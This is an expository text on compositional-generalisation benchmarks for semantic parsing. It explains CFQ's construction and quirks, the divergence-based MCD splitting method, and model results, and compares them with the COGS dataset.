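CFQ contains 239,357 questions, of which 108,786 are open questions such as "Who directed Inception?" and the rest are yes/no questions. The generator could have produced many more by repeating each question with other names, but it uses at most one set of names per question, so no two questions in CFQ differ only in their names. Otherwise, a split could put "Who directed Inception?" in training and "Who directed Goldfinger?" in the test set, and the two would be identical once placeholders replaced the names.

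The number of patterns is a better guide to the variety of the data. If entities and properties are ignored, CFQ still has 34,921 different query patterns. Keysers and colleagues compared this with other datasets for semantic parsing:

| Dataset | Questions | Query patterns |
|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery | 877 | 98 |
| ATIS | 5,280 | 751 |
| WikiSQL | 80,654 | 488 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 34,689 | 2,474 |
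| CFQ | 239,357 | 34,921 |

WikiSQL has a third as many questions as CFQ but about a seventieth as many query patterns, so most of its questions repeat the structure of others. CFQ's queries vary more in structure but cover a narrow range of subjects. Cui and colleagues count 51 different properties in them, most of them about films.

### What the generator does not control

Keysers and colleagues checked generated questions by hand and found that each had the correct query. They published a random sample of 50 and discussed three that sounded odd, each because of something in Freebase:

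- "Did Wallace Stevens influence Levi Seeley's spouse and parent?" refers to one person in both roles. Freebase contains 502 entities that are listed as a spouse of someone and a parent of someone in a way that lets such questions through, and some of these entries are plain errors. Anne Dacre, for example, appears as both the spouse and the parent of Christopher Conyers.
- Another question asks whether Kumudu Munasinghe was an employee of a film producer's country of nationality. Freebase uses a single entity for a country and its government, so a country can employ people.
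- A third asks which character had been influenced by Shakespeare, Cervantes's compatriot Calderón and others. When a film character is based on a real person, Freebase commonly uses one entity for both.

These strange questions do little to weaken the test. Their queries follow from the same rules as all the others, so a network trained only on CFQ can learn to parse "spouse and parent" just as it learns "writer and editor". A pretrained model might have more trouble, because it has learned from ordinary text what people usually say.

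Tsarkov and colleagues later found more problems of this sort when they revised the rules. Their revised grammar could not parse 4.4 per cent of CFQ's questions. They removed 9,037 questions that use "actor" as a role, as in "M0's actor". In CFQ this always means the actor who plays a character, never an actor in a film, so the query is sometimes surprising. Another 1,306 questions treat countries as organisations. Tsarkov and colleagues also noticed an apparent oversight in CFQ's rules for gender, which cover real people but not fictional characters.

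The English is less fluent than the three odd questions suggest. Cui and colleagues made a Wikidata version of CFQ that keeps its patterns, and a native speaker on their team rated 40 of its questions on a scale from 1 to 5. All were grammatical, but only 62 per cent scored 3 or more for fluency. The check by Keysers and colleagues did not measure fluency, and a question that makes sense can still be clumsy. However, the rating is one person's judgement of a small sample.

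The generator does not balance the answers to open questions either. The film *Promises Written in Water* is an answer 1,581 times, while Steven Spielberg is an answer 369 times. Grounding probably explains this. A question about someone who directed, wrote, starred in and art-directed the same film has few possible answers, and they tend to come from very small productions. A network that answers the questions directly could gain from guessing the common answers, but one that outputs queries never has to produce them.

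CFQ also fixes how each word relates to the database. Its rules always translate "directed" into the same Freebase property, and that translation appears many times in the training data. *Reflective Compositional Grounding for Natural-Language-to-SPARQL* (2026) contrasts this with querying a database whose structure is unfamiliar, where the system may have to translate a word into a property it has not encountered or into a chain of several properties. CFQ excludes this difficulty by design, so a high score is not evidence that a system could query such a database.

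Schmidt and colleagues' generator works in the opposite direction. It starts with a connected group of facts in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, and then words the whole group and each of its connected parts as questions. Every question therefore has an answer, and the designers know which smaller questions together contain the facts needed for a larger one. However, the language is simpler, and Schmidt and colleagues themselves call the sentence structures monotonous.

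Other researchers cannot easily extend CFQ, because Keysers and colleagues did not release the full grammar, and Cui and colleagues considered it too complex to reconstruct. In *Compositional Generalization in Dependency Parsing*, Goodwin, Reddy and colleagues (2021) wrote a context-free grammar that covers every question in CFQ, but it describes only the English, not the steps that lead to the query. Some copies of the dataset also lack the recorded structure, including the version in TensorFlow's catalogue, which contains only the questions and queries. These are enough to train a network on the ready-made splits, but measuring the compounds in a new split also requires the rule graphs.

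## Splitting the data so that combinations differ and parts do not

CFQ's rule graphs show which atoms and compounds each question contains, so a researcher can count both in any set of questions. Keysers and colleagues use these counts to divide the questions so that atoms have about the same frequencies in training and test but compounds do not. Their method, distribution-based compositionality assessment (DBCA), combines a formula for how much two sets differ with an algorithm that searches for a split with the desired differences.

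### The divergence formula

The formula works on frequencies. Dividing the count of each atom in the training set by the total count of all atoms there gives a list of shares, p₁, p₂ and so on, which add up to 1. The test set gives another such list, q₁, q₂ and so on. The Chernoff coefficient combines them:

C_α(P‖Q) = Σₖ pₖ^α · qₖ^(1−α)

P is the training distribution, Q is the test distribution, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The coefficient is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Subtracting it from 1 turns this measure of similarity into a measure of divergence. For a training set V and a test set W, the two divergences are

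D_A(V‖W) = 1 − C₀.₅(F_A(V) ‖ F_A(W))

D_C(V‖W) = 1 − C₀.₁(F_C(V) ‖ F_C(W))

where F_A stands for the frequencies of atoms and F_C for the weighted frequencies of compounds.

With the names left out, the four film questions form a training set of "Who directed [name]?" and "Did [name] produce [name]?" and a test set of "Who produced [name]?" and "Did [name] direct [name]?". The atoms are the two verbs and the two question patterns. Each makes up a quarter of the atoms in both sets, so each contributes 0.25^0.5 × 0.25^0.5 = 0.25 to the coefficient. The four contributions add up to 1, so the atom divergence is 0.

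Each question is now a single compound that joins a verb to a pattern. Each compound makes up half of its own set and does not appear in the other. A training compound contributes 0.5^0.1 × 0^0.9 = 0 to the coefficient, and a test compound contributes 0^0.1 × 0.5^0.9 = 0. The coefficient is therefore 0, so the compound divergence is 1.

The compound divergence depends on which compounds we count. Suppose we keep the names and also count one compound without a verb for each question, such as "Who [verb] Inception?". Each set then has four compounds, each with a share of 0.25. The two without a verb occur in both sets and each add 0.25 to the sets' similarity, so the divergence drops to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

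Even with ideal values on both measures, the four questions alone would be unfair in Geiger and colleagues' sense, because the divergences compare only frequencies and do not measure whether the training data determine the answers.

### Why atoms and compounds get different exponents

With α = 0.5, the training and test frequencies count equally, and any mismatch between them lowers the coefficient. This suits atoms, which should be equally frequent in both sets. For compounds, Keysers and colleagues cared more about whether a compound occurs in training at all than about whether its frequencies match exactly, so they chose α = 0.1, which gives even a small training frequency a large effect on the coefficient.

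The table shows how much one item adds to the coefficient at different frequencies.

| Share in training | Share in test | Contribution with α = 0.5 | Contribution with α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| 0.01% | 50% | 0.007 | 0.21 |
| 0% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1% | 0.07 | 0.015 |

For the second row, the calculation with α = 0.1 is 0.01^0.1 × 0.5^0.9 ≈ 0.63 × 0.54 ≈ 0.34. A compound that is fifty times rarer in the training set than in the test set still counts for about two thirds of what it would if its training frequency were also 0.5. To reach a high compound divergence, the split has to keep most compounds out of one set altogether, because making them rare in training is not enough.

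The limit of 0.02 on atom divergence is less strict than it looks, because it applies to all atoms together. In the hypothetical benchmark described earlier, "edit" occurred in 1 per cent of the training questions and 30 per cent of the test questions. If every question has ten atoms, the verb makes up 0.1 per cent of all atoms in the training set and 3 per cent in the test set. If the proportions among the other atoms stay the same, the atom divergence is only about 0.01, which is within the limit. A designer should therefore also compare the frequencies of individual atoms. Keysers and colleagues did this for one of their CFQ splits and found that the frequencies were closely aligned and that every atom in the test set also occurred in training.

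### Counting nested compounds once

Large compounds contain smaller ones. If a small compound occurs only inside one particular larger compound, counting both would count the same combination twice. To avoid this, Keysers and colleagues give each compound G in a question a weight:

w(G) = max over g of (1 − max over G′ of P(G′|G))

Here g is an occurrence of G in the question, G′ is any larger compound in the question that contains g, and P(G′|G) is the fraction of G's occurrences across the whole dataset that lie inside G′.

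Suppose 60 per cent of all occurrences of "directed [name]" are inside "Who directed [name]?", and no other larger compound in the question has a higher percentage. The weight of "directed [name]" in that question is then 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If it occurred only inside "Who directed [name]?", its weight would be 0 and only the larger compound would count. In a question where it appears in an unusual context, the highest percentage might be 5, which gives a weight of 0.95. If a compound occurs more than once in a question, its highest weight is used.

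A rule graph has too many subgraphs to include them all in the calculation. Keysers and colleagues generate a large selection, compute the weights and keep the subgraphs with the highest total weight. The compound divergence of a CFQ split is therefore based on only some of its compounds.

### The splitting algorithm

The algorithm is greedy, meaning it takes the best available step each time without looking ahead. Its inputs are a pool of examples, a target for each divergence and the desired ratio of training to test examples.

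1. Start with an empty training set and an empty test set, and choose the first example at random.
2. Alternate between adding an example to the training set and adding one to the test set, so that the ratio of their sizes stays as desired.
3. At each step, choose the example that keeps both divergences as close as possible to their targets.
4. At certain steps, allow the removal of an example. Otherwise the algorithm could get stuck with early choices that no single addition can improve on.

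The four film questions, with the names removed, can serve as a small pool to split, with targets of 0 for atom divergence and 1 for compound divergence. Suppose "Who directed [name]?" goes into training first. Of the candidates for the test set, "Who produced [name]?" and "Did [name] direct [name]?" each share one atom with it and give an atom divergence of 0.5, while "Did [name] produce [name]?" shares none and gives 1. The compound divergence is 1 for all three, so one of the two questions that share an atom goes into the test set.

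Suppose the algorithm takes "Who produced [name]?" and then has to choose another training question. "Did [name] produce [name]?" would give an atom divergence of 0.29 and "Did [name] direct [name]?" would give 0.65, so it chooses the first. The remaining question goes into the test set, which lowers the atom divergence to 0 and reproduces the original design.

Many splits of a large dataset have the same divergences. A particular compound may occur only in the training set of one split, only in the test set of another, and in both sets of a third, where the algorithm reached its target by separating other compounds. The splits vary because the algorithm makes random choices. Keysers and colleagues constructed several splits for each target so that the results would not depend on a single split.

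An MCD split is built to have the highest compound divergence the algorithm can reach while atom divergence stays at or below 0.02. On CFQ, the highest compound divergence Keysers and colleagues achieved was about 0.7. A value of 1 is impossible partly because some compounds occur in both the training and test sets however the questions are divided.

Each CFQ split has about 96,000 training questions and about 12,000 each for validation and test, together half of the dataset. Leaving out the other half lets the algorithm skip questions that would make the training and test sets more similar whichever set they were added to. Using more of the data would enlarge the training set but lower the compound divergence. Keysers and colleagues chose half after informal experiments.

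### How MCD splits differ from earlier ones

Keysers and colleagues applied the same measurements to several older ways of splitting data. Length splits, like the one in SCAN, divide examples by the length of either the input or the output. For CFQ queries, the boundary was seven conditions. A pattern split groups examples that have the same form once specific words are ignored, then randomly assigns each group to the training or test set. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues proposed this method for database queries in 2018.

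In the table, the length ratio is the average length of the training outputs divided by that of the test outputs.

| Split | CFQ: atom divergence | CFQ: compound divergence | CFQ: length ratio | SCAN: atom divergence | SCAN: compound divergence | SCAN: length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.01 | 0.000 | 0.047 | 1.00 |
| Output length | 0.033 | 0.176 | 0.49 | 0.034 | 0.437 | 0.37 |
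| Input length | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.58 | 0.106 | 0.380 | 0.50 |
| Output pattern | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.98 | 0.003 | 0.221 | 1.08 |
| Input pattern | 0.000 | 0.005 | 1.03 | 0.005 | 0.240 | 0.99 |
| MCD1 | 0.020 | 0.694 | 0.73 | 0.015 | 0.736 | 0.70 |
| MCD2 | 0.020 | 0.713 | 0.84 | 0.020 | 0.734 | 0.76 |
| MCD3 | 0.020 | 0.704 | 0.81 | 0.014 | 0.735 | 0.63 |

The length splits exceed the limit on atom divergence in both datasets, so their scores also reflect a changed mix of rules. The pattern splits have closely matched atoms, but on CFQ their compounds match almost as closely. No query pattern in the output-pattern split's test set occurs in training, but the pieces of those patterns occur in other training patterns. Withholding whole patterns from CFQ therefore creates a much easier test than the description suggests.

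The MCD splits also keep most test patterns out of the training data, although the algorithm is not designed to do this. Only 2 to 8 per cent of the query patterns in their CFQ test sets also occur in training, compared with 73 per cent for the random split. The overlap is larger on SCAN, at 26 to 32 per cent.

The training and test questions are hard to tell apart by reading them. Keysers and colleagues printed 20 random questions from each side of MCD1, and both lists mix short and long questions about similar subjects. One training question asks whether Marco Bellocchio produced, wrote and directed *Greek Pete*, and one test question asks whether Pixar employed an art director and Susham Bedi. In a length split, a reader could separate the training and test questions by length.

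One MCD1 test question is "Did a male film director edit and direct M0 and M1?" The training set contains "direct" 40,616 times and "edit" 31,776 times. It also has 1,432 questions that begin with "Did" and join two verbs before one object, and 909 that have one verb and two objects, but none that have two verbs and two objects.

### The first results

In the 2020 experiments, Keysers and colleagues trained three kinds of network from scratch: an LSTM with attention, a Transformer, and a Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. They chose the settings on a random split of CFQ and then kept them fixed. Choosing them on data that resembled the test set would have given the networks indirect information about it. They ran each experiment five times. The table gives the average percentage of exact matches, with the three MCD splits of each dataset combined.

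| Network | CFQ, random | CFQ, MCD | SCAN, random | SCAN, MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4 | 14.9 | 99.9 | 6.1 |
| Transformer | 98.5 | 17.9 | 100.0 | 1.1 |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0 | 18.9 | 99.9 | 1.2 |

A simple shortage of training data does not explain the low MCD scores. On random splits of CFQ, all three networks still got more than 95 per cent right with a tenth as many training questions.

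Between these extremes, Keysers and colleagues built at least three splits for each target compound divergence, in steps of 0.1. Average accuracy fell as the divergence rose. On SCAN it stayed close to 100 per cent up to a divergence of about 0.2, whereas on CFQ it began to fall earlier. Keysers and colleagues link this to CFQ's greater complexity, since it has far more rules.

The networks made similar mistakes. Every run of every network failed on about 5,000 of the 12,000 test questions in MCD1. These include the question about the male film director, for which the incorrect query left out the condition that he edited M1. Omitting a condition was the most common error, occurring in 43 to 49 per cent of test questions. For "What sibling of M0 was M1's parent?", a network added a relation, producing a query for a sibling of M1's parent. The training set contains "sibling of" followed by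 a name 2,331 times and a name followed by "'s parent" 1,222 times, but never "What sibling".

Later systems scored higher. Furrer and colleagues, also in 2020, found that the largest version of the pretrained T5 averaged 40.9 per cent on the CFQ splits. They also list LANE, a purpose-built system that solved SCAN's MCD splits completely, but they expected it to need changes before it could handle CFQ.

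Results from CGPS, another purpose-built system, show why it was useful to test on MCD splits as well as the older ones. CGPS separates the meanings of words from the structure of the command, and it scored 98.8 per cent on SCAN's "jump" split. Furrer and colleagues found that on the MCD splits it averaged only 2.0 per cent on SCAN and 7.1 per cent on CFQ, where it did worse than the general-purpose LSTM with attention. It had succeeded on "jump" by handling one kind of new combination, replacing one word with another, and this did not help when the training and test sets differed in many other combinations too.

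### What the correlation shows

Compound divergence predicts accuracy across splits far better (R² of 0.81 to 0.88) than length ratios do (0.11 to 0.22). Keysers and colleagues take this to mean that compound divergence captures the core of what made composition difficult for these networks. The correlation is strong evidence that the measure tracks something relevant, because they deliberately varied compound divergence over a wide range while keeping the atoms similar.

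The correlation does not show that compounds alone caused the decline, because other properties of the split change when the algorithm separates compounds. In the MCD splits of CFQ, the test set has longer outputs and mostly new query patterns. To isolate the effect of compounds, a designer would also have to keep these properties constant while raising the compound divergence.

Furrer and colleagues broke down the results of a small T5 by length on CFQ's MCD1 and SCAN's MCD3. In both splits, accuracy was 0 on examples longer than any in training, with or without pretraining. At least on these examples, a network that could compose but could not produce longer outputs would have got the same score. When a network omits conditions from a query, the cause could likewise be a failure to compose or a failure to produce longer outputs, since the omission also shortens the query.

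All three networks did worse on CFQ's output-length split than on other splits with a similar compound divergence. Its training queries are on average only half as long as its test queries, and its atoms match less well between training and test. When length differs this much, compound divergence no longer predicts the score. The R² for length may be low partly because training and test lengths differed much less in most of the other splits, and a factor that hardly varies cannot explain much variation.

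Keysers and colleagues found that accuracy on older SCAN splits also falls as compound divergence rises, but more steeply than on splits made by the algorithm. All the older splits with both low accuracy and low compound divergence had a relatively high atom divergence. The "turn left" split, on which networks do well, has a lower compound divergence than the "jump" split and a slightly lower atom divergence (0.07 instead of 0.08). Its training set also contains more of the data, 94 per cent instead of 63 per cent.

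The link between divergence and difficulty may not hold when the dataset itself changes. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) created variants of SCAN and COGS with different numbers of ways to build each type of phrase. For example, a noun phrase can be simple, like "a cat", or contain another phrase, like "a cat on a mat". Transformers generalised better when the training data had more of this variety. Moisio and colleagues point out that this contradicts the negative correlation between compound divergence and accuracy.

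The formula may be part of the explanation. Suppose a training set and a test set contain the same compounds in the same proportions, and the training set then gains an equal amount of compounds that the test set does not use. Each shared compound's share of the training set halves, so the coefficient falls to 0.5^0.1 ≈ 0.93 and the compound divergence rises from 0 to 0.07. The test is no harder, and the extra variety may even help the network. Compound divergence is therefore safer for comparing splits of one dataset than for comparing different datasets.

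### Equal divergence, unequal difficulty

Splits with nearly the same compound divergence can differ greatly in difficulty. The three MCD splits of CFQ have compound divergences between 0.69 and 0.71, but the Universal Transformer got 37.4 per cent of MCD1 right, 8.1 per cent of MCD2 and 11.3 per cent of MCD3.

Goodwin and colleagues found a similar spread with an easier task. They trained Stanza, a program that marks which words in a sentence depend on which others, on 22 splits of CFQ. Stanza predicts each link separately, so it does not have to produce a long query symbol by symbol. The measure closest to exact match is the share of questions in which every link between content words is correct. This was 99.9 per cent on the random split, 96.6 per cent on MCD1, 71.4 per cent on MCD2 and 56.8 per cent on MCD3.

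Across all 22 splits, each rise of 0.1 in compound divergence lowered this share by about 2.9 points on average. The decline was uneven, and the splits with a divergence of 0.4 were easier than those with 0.2 or 0.3. The parser did worst on MCD3, while most of the networks that output queries did worst on MCD2, so difficulty depends on the model and the task as well as on the split.

Goodwin and colleagues looked at whether the grammar could explain why networks do worse on some MCD splits than on others. A split might be harder if its larger constructions differed more between training and test, or if more of its constructions were missing from training. They compared the three MCD splits at each level of complexity and found little difference in either respect. Fewer than seven constructions seemed to be responsible for most of the difficulty in each split.

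MCD splits are built using a single number for the difference between training and test compounds, so after a failure a researcher still has to find out which combinations were new and which of them caused the errors. COGS avoids this problem by withholding combinations chosen and named in advance.

This variation can also change how models rank. In Furrer and colleagues' results on SCAN, a medium-sized T5 got 26.2 per cent on MCD1 and the largest T5 got 7.9 per cent, but on MCD3 the largest did better, with 16.8 per cent against 12.1. This complicates their argument for using MCD splits as a single, comprehensive measure, which they recommend because SCAN's older splits rank models inconsistently, so that a Transformer can beat a rival on one and lose to it on another. An average over three MCD splits is more reliable than a score on one, but the separate scores show how much the result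 depends on the choice of split.

### More training data and more rules

In the original experiments, accuracy at each level of divergence rose with the size of the training set, but the gains became small at about 80,000 questions for CFQ and 6,000 commands for SCAN. Keysers and colleagues concluded that more data might not be enough. Tsarkov and colleagues examined this in 2020 with \*-CFQ, whose largest datasets contain nearly ten million questions. They kept the Transformer's size fixed and trained it for 500,000 steps instead of 35,000.

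They first repeated the compound divergence experiment with training sets ranging from about 10,000 to a million questions. The table shows the average percentage of test questions that the Transformer got wrong. Each average covers up to 36 splits, with five runs per split.

| Compound divergence | 10,314 training questions | 103,132 | 1,031,270 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 23.2 | 13.0 | 1.8 |
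| 0.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 | 4.0 |
| 0.4 | 83.8 | 60.7 | 22.4 |
| 0.6 | 97.9 | 86.1 | 43.6 |

On the random splits, increasing the training data beyond 100,000 questions brought no improvement. At a compound divergence of 0.6, the same increase halved the error rate, with no sign yet of a plateau. Someone who tested only on random splits would therefore have wrongly concluded that the additional data were useless. Even with a million training questions, a modest divergence of 0.2 still led to eight times as many errors as a random split.

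The results also show that compound divergence is an incomplete measure of difficulty. At a divergence of 0.4, the Transformer failed on most of the test questions when trained on 100,000 questions, but on less than a quarter of them when trained on a million. A score on such a split therefore means little unless the reader knows the size of the training set.

Tsarkov and colleagues chose their splits from a pool ten times as large as CFQ, and their accuracies with little training data were lower than in the original experiments. They attribute this to the splitting algorithm, which tends to produce harder splits from a larger pool even when the divergence and training size stay the same.

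The other main experiment varied the number of rules. Tsarkov and colleagues started with 412 rules and added vocabulary, such as film genres and religions, or sentence structures, such as "In which TV program did M1 play". They split the data randomly so that they could change the number of rules without deliberately making the compounds differ between training and test.

With every dataset, the error rate fell as the training set grew and then levelled off, usually between 100,000 and 300,000 questions. With both kinds of addition, which brought the total to 799 rules, the error rate levelled off at about three times that of the base set. Tsarkov and colleagues suspect that the error rate stopped falling mainly because they kept the network size and number of steps fixed, so larger networks might continue to improve.

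New structures were much harder for the Transformer than new words. One dataset added 187 vocabulary rules and 4 structural rules to the base grammar, which multiplied the number of possible questions by about 26. Another added only 2 vocabulary rules and 15 structural rules, which multiplied the number by 1.28. Yet the Transformer's error rate was considerably higher on the second dataset, almost as high as on the dataset with all the additions. The number of rules or possible questions is therefore a poor guide to a dataset's difficulty.

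Adding rules changes the test questions as well as the training questions, so the higher error rates could be due to harder tests. To rule this out, Tsarkov and colleagues kept the test set fixed at 95,742 questions from the base grammar and changed only the training data. They combined a fixed number of base questions with up to eight million questions that the base rules could not generate.

With only 10,000 base questions, the additional questions helped, but less when they came from a larger set of new rules. With 100,000 base questions, large additions made the Transformer worse. When the additional questions outnumbered the base questions by almost a hundred to one, the error rate was about as high as if there had been only 10,000 base questions.

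Tsarkov and colleagues then repeated the base questions so that they made up at least half of the training data. The set of distinct questions was the same as before, but the additional data now helped in most cases, so the earlier harm had come from the proportions of the training data. This supports the requirement that atoms have similar frequencies in training and test, and suggests that it is not enough for every atom in the test to occur somewhere in training.

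## Withholding chosen combinations with the COGS generator

An algorithm picks the new combinations in an MCD split, but Kim and Linzen picked those in COGS by hand. They kept these combinations out of the training data and put them in the generalisation set. They chose 21 kinds of new combination, inspired by generalisations that people make when learning a language. For example, children as young as 20 months can understand a noun in a grammatical role they have not heard it in before.

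### A grammar with gaps

The sentences in COGS come from a probabilistic grammar, in which every choice between rules has a fixed probability. Most sentence patterns, such as a verb with a subject and an object, have a probability of about 5 per cent. Patterns with an embedded clause, such as "Emma said that the cat danced", have a probability of about 8 per cent, which is closer to their share of real text. The vocabulary has 403 common nouns, 100 names and 113 verbs. Within each class, a few words are very common and most are rare, as in natural language. Kim and Linzen estimate that the grammar's sentence types account for 70 to 80 per cent of the sentences in five collections of English.

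They sampled 30,000 different sentences and put 24,000 in the training set, 3,000 in a development set and 3,000 in the in-distribution test set. They then added 155 items to the training set, bringing it to 24,155. Of these, 140 each give the meaning of a single word, as a dictionary would, and 15 are exposure examples.

This grammar never produces the withheld combinations, so they appear in neither the training set nor the in-distribution test set. For the generalisation set, Kim and Linzen wrote a separate grammar for each of the 21 cases and drew 1,000 sentences from each. All the cases share one training set, so a researcher trains a single network and gets 21 scores, whereas SCAN requires training a new network for each split.

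### From one exposure to a test sentence

The word "hedgehog" occurs in one training sentence, as a subject:

A hedgehog ate the cake → \*cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄)

The numbers are word positions, counted from zero. The asterisk marks a noun with "the". The theme of an event is the thing it happens to. The logical form describes an event, x₂, in which a hedgehog, x₁, eats the cake, x₄.

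In the generalisation set, "hedgehog" is always an object:

The baby liked the hedgehog → \*baby(x₁); \*hedgehog(x₄); like.agent(x₂, x₁) AND like.theme(x₂, x₄)

A network can work this out by combining the exposure example, which shows what "hedgehog" contributes to a logical form, with the many sentences where other nouns show that the object of "liked" is the theme. Kim and Linzen also put the word in an embedded clause in some test sentences, as in "A girl said that Emma called the hedgehog", because Hadley's strong systematicity requires generalisation to embedded clauses.

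Other words, such as "shark", appear in the training set only in isolation, paired with their meanings, and the network is tested on sentences that use "shark" as a subject in one case and as an object in another.

### The five categories

Kim and Linzen group the 21 cases into five categories:

| Category | Cases | Example in training | Example in the generalisation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar word in a new grammatical role | 9 | A hedgehog ate the cake. | The baby liked the hedgehog. |
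| Modified phrase in a new grammatical role | 1 | Noah ate the cake on the plate. | The cake on the table burned. |
| Deeper nesting | 2 | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table. | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor. |
| Verb in a different construction | 6 | The crocodile blessed William. | A muffin was blessed. |
| Verb class | 3 | A cobra helped a dog. | The cobra froze. |

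The last category depends on a difference between verbs that word order does not show. In "The dog smiled", the dog is the agent, but in "The lake froze", the lake is the theme, because freezing happens to it. The training data contain "cobra" only as an agent and "froze" only with other nouns. To interpret "The cobra froze", the network has to infer the cobra's role from the verb and ignore the noun's role in training.

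### Lexical and structural generalisation

Eighteen of the cases test lexical generalisation, in which a known word appears in a known structure, but in a position where the network has not seen that word. "The baby liked the hedgehog" has the same structure as thousands of other possible sentences, and only "hedgehog" is new in its position. Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers*, compare this to filling slots in a fixed template.

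The other three cases test structural generalisation, in which the sentence structure is new. In one, phrases such as "on the plate" modify only objects in training, but the test sentences attach them to subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned". The other two cases test deeper nesting. One extends chains of clauses and the other extends chains of prepositional phrases, such as "in the bottle on the table", from at most two levels in training to between three and twelve in testing. Weißenhorn and colleagues regard structural cases as the real test of compositionality, since speakers can keep building new structures without limit, whereas a template has a fixed number of slots.

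### The 2020 results

Kim and Linzen trained a Transformer and two LSTMs, one of which reads the sentence in both directions. They ran each network five times. The table gives the average percentage of exact matches, with the standard deviation across runs for the generalisation set.

| Network | In-distribution test set | Generalisation set |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 35 (± 6) |
| LSTM | 99 | 32 (± 6) |
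| Bidirectional LSTM | 99 | 16 (± 8) |

The runs differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the order of the training examples. The seed hardly affected the in-distribution scores but changed the generalisation scores a great deal. A Transformer with almost five times as many parameters averaged 20 per cent, with a standard deviation of 26 points. A single run is therefore weak evidence of what an architecture can do. In 2023, Sun and colleagues retrained the Transformer with the original settings and got 56 per cent, although their scoring ignored trivial differences such as spacing.

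The averages also hide large differences between cases. The Transformer got 99 per cent right when a verb seen only in active sentences during training appeared in passive ones, but none when a name seen only as a bare word appeared as a subject. Kim and Linzen suggest that the passive was so easy because the logical form of "The book was seen" is also the beginning of the logical form of "The book was seen by Emma", so the network got extra training on it.

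Every network scored between 0 and 2 per cent on the structural cases. The few correct answers were all for prepositional phrases nested three deep, the smallest depth not seen in training, and their outputs were no longer than the training outputs.

Many of the errors on lexical cases were different, in that the network built the right structure but got one word wrong. For "A frog burned Sophia", it might produce a logical form that is correct except for having "director" in place of "frog". Kim (2022), in the lecture slides *Compositional Linguistic Generalization in Artificial Neural Networks*, reports that such single-word errors made up 17 per cent of the Transformer's outputs, 43 per cent of the LSTM's and 56 per cent of the bidirectional LSTM's.

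The passive case shows how much this can distort a comparison. The LSTM scored 48 per cent, about half the Transformer's score, but only 7 of its 2,591 errors had the wrong structure. The Transformer made only 49 errors, but 39 of them had the wrong structure. The LSTM therefore got the structure of the passive right slightly more often than the Transformer, and nearly all its errors were in the verb, role or position.

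### A hundred examples instead of one

When Kim and Linzen gave the networks 100 exposure examples per word, "hedgehog" appeared as the subject of 100 different sentences but still never as an object. The Transformer rose to 63 per cent, the LSTM to 54 per cent and the bidirectional LSTM to 50 per cent.

| Case | Transformer, 1 example | Transformer, 100 | LSTM, 1 example | LSTM, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
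| Subject to object, common noun ("hedgehog") | 31 | 86 | 18 | 91 |
| Subject to object, name ("Lina") | 30 | 54 | 6 | 54 |
| Object to subject, common noun ("cockroach") | 87 | 86 | 51 | 97 |
| Bare noun to subject ("shark") | 17 | 83 | 3 | 0 |
| Modified object to modified subject | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| More deeply nested clauses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| More deeply nested prepositional phrases | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

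The extra examples raised the LSTM's score on "hedgehog" from 18 to 91 per cent, even though the tested combination was still new to it. Most of its original errors on this word therefore came from the word's rarity. The extra examples of "shark" did not help, perhaps because they all repeated the word on its own.

The structural cases did not benefit. There was no reason to expect them to, because they do not depend on a rare word and the exposure examples show no new structures.

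Later networks solved most of the lexical cases but not the structural ones. Yao and Koller (2022) compared results from many models in *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*. The pretrained T5 averaged 97 per cent on the lexical cases but scored 0, 0 and 9 per cent on the three structural ones. Its overall score was still as high as 83 per cent because 18 of the 21 cases are lexical. A model that solved every lexical case and no structural ones would score 86 per cent.

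Two parsers with built-in rules for combining meanings did much better. One of them, the AM-Parser, scored 78 per cent on modified subjects and at least 99 per cent on both nesting cases. One sequence-to-sequence model scored 100 per cent on everything, but its developers had used a grammar to create extra training examples with deeper nesting. According to Yao and Koller, it could handle the depths in these examples but nothing deeper. Adding such examples puts the depths that the designer withheld back into the training data, so the score no longer measures generalisation to new depths.

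These structures cause trouble in part-of-speech tagging as well as in translation into logical forms. Yao and Koller trained T5 to label each word in a COGS sentence with its part of speech. It scored 98 per cent on the lexical cases but no more than 4 per cent on any structural case. A simple program that gave each word its most frequent label from training scored at least 92 per cent on all of them.

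### Matched frequencies or missing combinations

COGS and the MCD splits of CFQ reflect different views of what a test should control. Kim and Linzen require that the tested combinations never occur in training, which they call a stronger definition of compositionality. They object that an MCD split may not correspond to any principled linguistic difference between training and test. The splitting algorithm looks for high compound divergence, and there may be no general linguistic description of what it withholds, whereas each case in COGS can be described in a sentence.

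Keysers and colleagues want the atoms in the training and test data to match so that the score reflects only how they are combined. They also argue that splits based on a single property, such as length, test one "intuitive but rather arbitrary" aspect of composition. COGS came later, and its 21 cases cover much more than one property, but they still reflect their designers' choices. A system can be built to suit a known list of cases. CGPS, for example, solved SCAN's "jump" split but then failed on the MCD splits.

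| | COGS | MCD splits of CFQ |
|---|---|---|
| Tested combinations | never occur in training | mostly absent from training, but some occur in both sets |
| Frequencies of words and rules | not matched | matched, with atom divergence of at most 0.02 |
| Description of what is new | one named combination per case | many combinations, with no common description |
| Output length | much greater in the nesting cases | somewhat greater in the test set |
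| Result | a score for each case | one score for each split |

The results with 100 exposure examples support Keysers and colleagues on the lexical cases. "Hedgehog" occurs in one of 24,155 training examples but in at least one of every 21 test sentences, making it more than a thousand times as frequent in the test. Much of the failure disappeared when that gap narrowed. The original score measures both learning a word from one example and using it in a new role.

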